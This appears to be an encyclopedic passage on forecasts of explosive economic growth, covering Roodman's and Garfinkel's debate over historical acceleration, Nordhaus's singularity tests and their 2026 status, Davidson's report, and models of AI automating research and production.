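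Davidson mainly objected that Roodman's model effectively assumes that more output leads to more people. The demographic transition broke that link around 1880. Davidson thought advanced AI could restore the feedback, since a richer economy could build more AI systems, which could produce more ideas. But a model that assumes the feedback never stopped can't predict when it will resume. This seems to be the strongest objection to using 2047 as a forecast, because it also explains why growth has been slower than the model predicts.

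Davidson also tested how much the starting growth rate affects the predicted date. Roodman's model gives a median date of 2043 for growth of 30% a year. When Davidson lowered the model's 2020 growth rate to 2%, roughly the rate in the richest economies, the date moved to 2110 or later. With 3.5%, close to the recent world average, it was about 2075. He called these adjustments hacky and thought they might go too far if recent growth has been unusually slow. Even so, they move the date more than any choice of data does in Roodman's GWP fits.

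### Whether growth accelerated before the industrial revolution

All of these models rely on estimates of ancient population. In *Does economic history point toward a singularity* (2020), Ben Garfinkel found very little evidence that those estimates show growth accelerating before the industrial revolution. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC ultimately come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

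Roodman notes that published world totals rarely differ by more than 30%, but also that the researchers who compiled them copied and adjusted one another's figures, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. To test the effect of errors in the early data, he raised or lowered the whole series, changing the oldest figures by a factor of 2.7 and recent ones hardly at all. The explosion year stayed between 2043 and 2050. This suggests that errors in a single direction matter little, but the test doesn't cover errors in one date's figure relative to the next.

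The acceleration in Roodman's population data before 1500 depends on the figure for the year 1. In his data, the population grew from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 168 million in the year 1 and 438 million in 1500. That is about 0.037% a year in the first period and 0.064% in the second. If there were 250 million people in the year 1, the rates would be about 0.041% and 0.037%, and the acceleration would disappear. That number is about 50% above Roodman's figure, which is within the 75% error allowed for that year by the uncertainty index he used to weight his data.

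Garfinkel also estimated the scale effect using only population data up to 1700, before the industrial revolution. He got a range of roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for exponential growth. Giving longer periods more weight made the estimate significantly positive, but mainly because of one data point, the growth between 10,000 and 5000 BC. Without it, the estimate was again indistinguishable from zero until about the industrial revolution. He added that a single jump from no growth to steady 2% growth would also produce a positive estimate in a regression on the whole record. A good fit to all of history is therefore weak evidence that growth accelerated smoothly.

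Garfinkel leaned toward seeing the industrial revolution as a single break. Before it, people got nearly all their energy from plants, which they ate, burned or fed to animals, and coal removed the limit this placed on their energy supply. A theory based on population also fits poorly with the revolution beginning in Britain, since China had something like thirty times as many people and similarly advanced technology. Newer population estimates based on radiocarbon dates often show short surges, perhaps from intensive farming, followed by stagnation or decline. But Garfinkel gave about a one in three chance that these estimates are useless for settling the question, and described the overall state of knowledge as ignorance.

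The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, accepted that the data between the years 1 and 1500 were probably too noisy to show acceleration. He thought this removed one piece of evidence for smooth acceleration but gave little support to separate jumps. A model of separate jumps, like Hanson's fits, has more adjustable numbers, which make it easier to match to the data. Growth also accelerated over several centuries after 1500, and a sudden switch between two steady rates doesn't reproduce this. Garfinkel answered that a transition could easily take a few centuries, and that crops brought from the Americas had caused part of the early growth.

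Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong value. Only Kremer's simple model needs B to equal 1, and any B above zero makes growth explode. Garfinkel agreed that whether B is above zero was the more important question. The reply weakens Garfinkel's case against hyperbolic growth in general, but it doesn't show that growth was hyperbolic before 1700. A range from −0.2 to 0.5 rules out Kremer's value of 1, but it allows both exponential growth (B = 0) and a scale effect only slightly smaller than Roodman's 0.55.

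Roodman also conceded that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes, as his model's failure to predict the nineteenth century suggests, and that they may all be over. Garfinkel thought that two past jumps could still justify a better than even chance of at least one more, depending on one's prior assumptions.

On Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky considered what would follow if better data proved Garfinkel right. Roodman's extrapolation would need replacing, but Karnofsky expected an extrapolation based on growth modes to still show a good chance of explosive growth this century. Most growth models also predict an explosion if machines take over both research and production, regardless of how ancient economies grew. He concluded that his case for taking explosive growth seriously would be somewhat weaker but would still hold.

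## 2021 to 2026: Nordhaus's tests, Davidson's report and the evidence since

Extra output no longer leads to extra people, so a forecast of renewed acceleration needs some other feedback from output to growth. The main candidate is machines that can do the work of people. The Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of such a change in American statistics, and Tom Davidson asked whether growth theory gives any reason to expect it.

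### When cheap computing speeds up the whole economy

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017) uses "singularity" to mean a boundary after which improvements in computing and AI make economic growth rise rapidly and keep rising. It began as a 2015 working paper and appeared in a journal in 2021. The figures below come from the January 2017 revision.

The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. Cheaper computation doesn't necessarily speed up economic growth, because production also requires labor, energy and materials. The effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily producers switch between inputs when relative prices change. If σ is 2, a 1% fall in the relative price of information raises its use relative to other inputs by about 2%, so information's share of total spending grows. If σ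 is below 1, relative use rises by a smaller percentage than the price falls, so information's share shrinks.

Nordhaus put this into a standard growth model with two inputs, labor and information capital:

growth of output = θ·(h + growth of capital) + (1 − θ)·n

Here θ is capital's share of income, h is the rate at which information capital improves, and n is the growth rate of labor. If σ is below 1, θ falls toward zero and output eventually grows only as fast as labor. If σ is above 1, θ rises toward one, output becomes proportional to effective capital, and its growth rate approaches h + s·Y/K, where s is the share of output invested. Because Y/K grows at the rate h, output growth rises without limit. Output still remains finite at every date, unlike in hyperbolic growth.

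Nordhaus simulated an economy with σ at 1.25, a constant amount of labor, and capital that improved by 10% a year. Growth took off after about 70 years. Wages rose too, by 200% a year in year 80, even though labor's share of income was approaching zero.

Consumers could also shift their spending toward goods that computing makes cheaper, but this could raise growth only to the rate of the fastest-improving sector. US spending in 89 categories since 1929 shifted slightly away from goods that were becoming relatively cheaper, which lowered consumption growth by about 0.1% a year.

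### Nordhaus's six tests

To estimate when the singularity would arrive, Nordhaus defined it as growth above 20% a year. In his simulation, growth passed that rate when capital's share of income passed 80%, so he asked when the share would reach 80% if present trends continued.

| Test | Sign of an approaching singularity | What US data showed | Date if the trend continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution between capital and labor | σ above 1 | Near 1: 1.08 without a time trend in the estimate, 0.66 with one | None |
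| Productivity growth | Rising | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | None |
| Capital's share of income | Rising toward 100% | Rising by almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital relative to output | Rising ever faster | Falling by 0.2% a year in 2000–2012 | None |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising toward 100% | Intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012, and information equipment from 1.8% to 3.7% | More than 100 years away |
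| Productivity outside information technology | Accelerating, if official figures miss improvements in computers | No general acceleration | None |

In the last test, if statisticians had underestimated how much computers improved, measured productivity would rise in the many industries that used them. An airline, for example, would seem to produce more from the same inputs. But between 1987 and 2014, only computer and electronics manufacturing had exceptional productivity growth, at almost 8% a year.

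Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, because four tests were negative or ambiguous and the other two pointed to a date about a century away. In the introduction to the 2021 version, he called this conclusion tentative but said the tests "can give early warning signs".

The main objection is that the warning could come very late. Extending the trend in capital's share assumes that σ stays roughly constant. In Nordhaus's model, the ratio of capital's share to labor's share grows at (1 − 1/σ) times the rate at which effective capital outgrows labor. Raising σ from 1.25 to 2 makes that ratio grow 2.5 times as fast. If a new kind of AI moved σ from below 1 to well above it, income shares from earlier decades would show no sign of the change.

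Nordhaus saw no reason why σ should be constant, and one of his own examples supports the objection. Going from two pilots to one in an aircraft doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none makes it infinite. Before the last pilot is removed, the statistics show only an ordinary improvement. The tests are therefore better at showing whether a takeoff has begun than at ruling one out for the rest of the century.

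### The tests in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* repeats three of Nordhaus's tests and adds others, for a total of twelve indicators. In its July 2026 update, six were neutral, four gave mild evidence of a transformation and two gave strong evidence. The researchers saw no decisive evidence overall.

US output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew by 2.2% a year from late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but only equal to the average since 1947. The Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* puts growth over the latest year at 2.1%. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the gains so far to developments before AI, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record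 low*.

Nordhaus's test of capital's share now gives a more positive result than when he wrote. Labor's share of nonfarm business income fell to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. It was 66.2% in late 1960, according to Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). A broader measure, pay and benefits as a share of all US income, was 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half.

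Even so, the implied date has barely moved. The share of nonfarm business income that doesn't go to labor is now 47.2%, and if it rises by 0.47 percentage points a year, the rate Nordhaus used, it will reach 80% around 2096. The trend also began long before modern AI, and Nordhaus warned that housing and measurement problems might account for much of it.

Information technology's share of capital is rising again. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds that information equipment has regained the share of business equipment it had in the early 2000s, and that software and research have continued to gain share among all business assets. The lab rates two indicators strong, the software and research share and capital's share of income. But it compares each series with its estimated level in 2010, so a steady, long-running trend can be rated strong without speeding up.

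The lab left out Nordhaus's test of the ratio of capital to output because it is unclear which way the ratio should move. In a highly automated economy, each machine might produce much more, which would lower the ratio. Nordhaus's negative result on that test is therefore weaker evidence against a singularity than it appears.

### Davidson's explanation of acceleration and steady growth

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defined explosive growth as GWP growing by more than 30% a year, a higher threshold than Nordhaus's and about ten times the current rate. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had put the chance of AI that drives growth of 20–30% a year at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Davidson asked whether economics gave good reason to dismiss such estimates.

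The historical record offers evidence both for and against explosive growth. In Roodman's data, GWP growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% soon after 1900. If that pattern continued, growth would reach 30% a year within decades. But income per person in the richest economies has grown at a fairly steady 2% a year for about 150 years.

Davidson explained both facts with the idea of an accumulable input, one that increases when output does. A richer economy can build more machines and pay for more research. For most of history it also supported more people, so labor, capital and technology were all accumulable. Together they had increasing returns, meaning that doubling all three more than doubled output, and growth accelerated. After the demographic transition, labor no longer increased with output. Capital and technology did not have increasing returns on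 their own, and growth settled at a steady rate as the rising number of researchers offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

This account explains why acceleration stopped, which a single hyperbola cannot. It still relies on the disputed evidence that growth accelerated before the industrial revolution. But Davidson's case for explosive growth also draws on many models designed to explain recent steady growth, which predict an explosion if capital can replace labor very effectively.

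Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was "plausible but far from certain". He also considered stagnation highly plausible, because slower population growth will probably mean slower growth in the number of researchers.

Economists in the most comprehensive survey Davidson found were far more confident in ordinary growth. All of them gave at least a 90% chance that growth in income per person would average below 5% a year until 2100, and their mean forecast was 2.1%. Davidson gave several reasons to discount these forecasts. The respondents saw growth rates only from 1900 to 2000, and they rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10. None of the questions mentioned advanced AI or covered explosive growth.

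### How AI could restore the feedback

A small model shows what replacing labor would change. Suppose output is

Y = A·K^α

where A is technology and K is the stock of machines, including AI systems. The exponent α measures how much of production depends on machines, and all other inputs are fixed. The economy invests a constant share of output in new machines. If machines also do the research, Charles Jones's research equation applies with machines in place of people, so technology increases by g·K^ψ·A^φ a year. Ignoring wear and tear, and with φ below 1, output becomes infinite in finite time if

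ψ > (1 − α)·(1 − φ)

This is the condition for a positive B in Jones's version of Kremer's model, with machines in place of the people whose numbers grew when extra food led to extra births. If machines can do all the work and nothing else is scarce, α is 1 and the right-hand side is zero. The economy then explodes however quickly ideas get harder to find, as long as more research still produces some progress. If α is below 1, the result depends on φ.

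Evidence published in 2026 suggests that φ is low. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve (not Charles Jones), López-Salido and Philippon (2026) studied total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital do not explain. Economists usually assume that productivity grows by a constant percentage. The alternative is that it grows by a constant amount, so its percentage growth rate falls as its level rises.

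The difference is easiest to see in the United States after the Second World War. When Jones and colleagues fitted both models to data from 1947 to 1983, the constant-percentage model predicted far higher productivity for 1984 to 2019 than actually occurred, while the constant-amount model stayed close to the actual path. With productivity set to 1 in 1947, it rose by about 0.025 each year. At that pace, annual growth would fall from 2.5% at first to about 0.8% in 2026 and about 0.5% by 2100.

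They then compared the two models' ten-year forecasts using US data from 1890 to 2022. By the end of the period, the statistical weight on the constant-amount model was close to 100%, even when they began by strongly favoring the constant-percentage model. The constant-amount model also did better in most of the 23 countries sampled, where the constant-percentage model's ten-year forecast errors were 30% to 60% larger.

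This is strong evidence against treating steady percentage growth as the default, and it makes continued slowing more likely if nothing else changes. It is weaker evidence against a future acceleration, because the yearly increase in US productivity more than tripled between about 1930 and 1950, which neither model predicted. Jones and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't reject growth that compounds only weakly.

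They infer from constant yearly increases that φ is close to zero. But the number of researchers has grown exponentially, so if researchers produce the gains, each one now adds less and φ must be below zero. If their number grew by 4% a year while productivity grew by 1.5%, and ψ were one, constant increases would require a φ of about −2.7. Even with fully automated research, growth would then become explosive only if α were above about 0.73, and capital's present share of income is a little under half. To reach that threshold, AI would have to take over a large part of the remaining work in production, in addition to automating research.

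### Tasks that stay slow

The bottleneck objection is that some tasks will resist automation and hold back everything that depends on them. Nordhaus's examples include examining patients and reading bedtime stories to children. If the other tasks become almost free, these account for most of the cost, and further progress in computing hardly matters. This is the σ < 1 case of his model, applied to tasks.

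As an extreme example, suppose an economy must perform all its tasks in fixed proportions, and machines perform a fraction f of them instantly and for free. The workers move to the remaining tasks, and output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f). Automating half the tasks doubles output, automating 90% raises it tenfold, and 99% a hundredfold. If the last 10% can never be automated, automation can raise output at most tenfold.

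So the objection is strong against output growing without limit, but much weaker against a period of explosive growth. At Davidson's threshold of 30% a year, a tenfold rise takes about nine years. If automation took twenty years, growth would average about 12%, below the threshold but still far above anything in the record. The limit is also higher if people can partly replace slow tasks with fast ones. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) between tasks of 0.5 instead of zero, automating 90% of them would raise output a hundredfold. But real machines are not free, and building enough of them would take time.

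Nordhaus also discusses a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in which machines take over old tasks while innovation keeps creating complex new ones that people do better. But he thought automation could outpace the creation of new tasks if machines took over the job of automating them.

Research may have bottlenecks of its own. Under the fixed-proportions formula, automating half of all research tasks would only double the speed of research. Most of the gain comes from automating the last tasks, which may include choosing good questions and inventing new methods.
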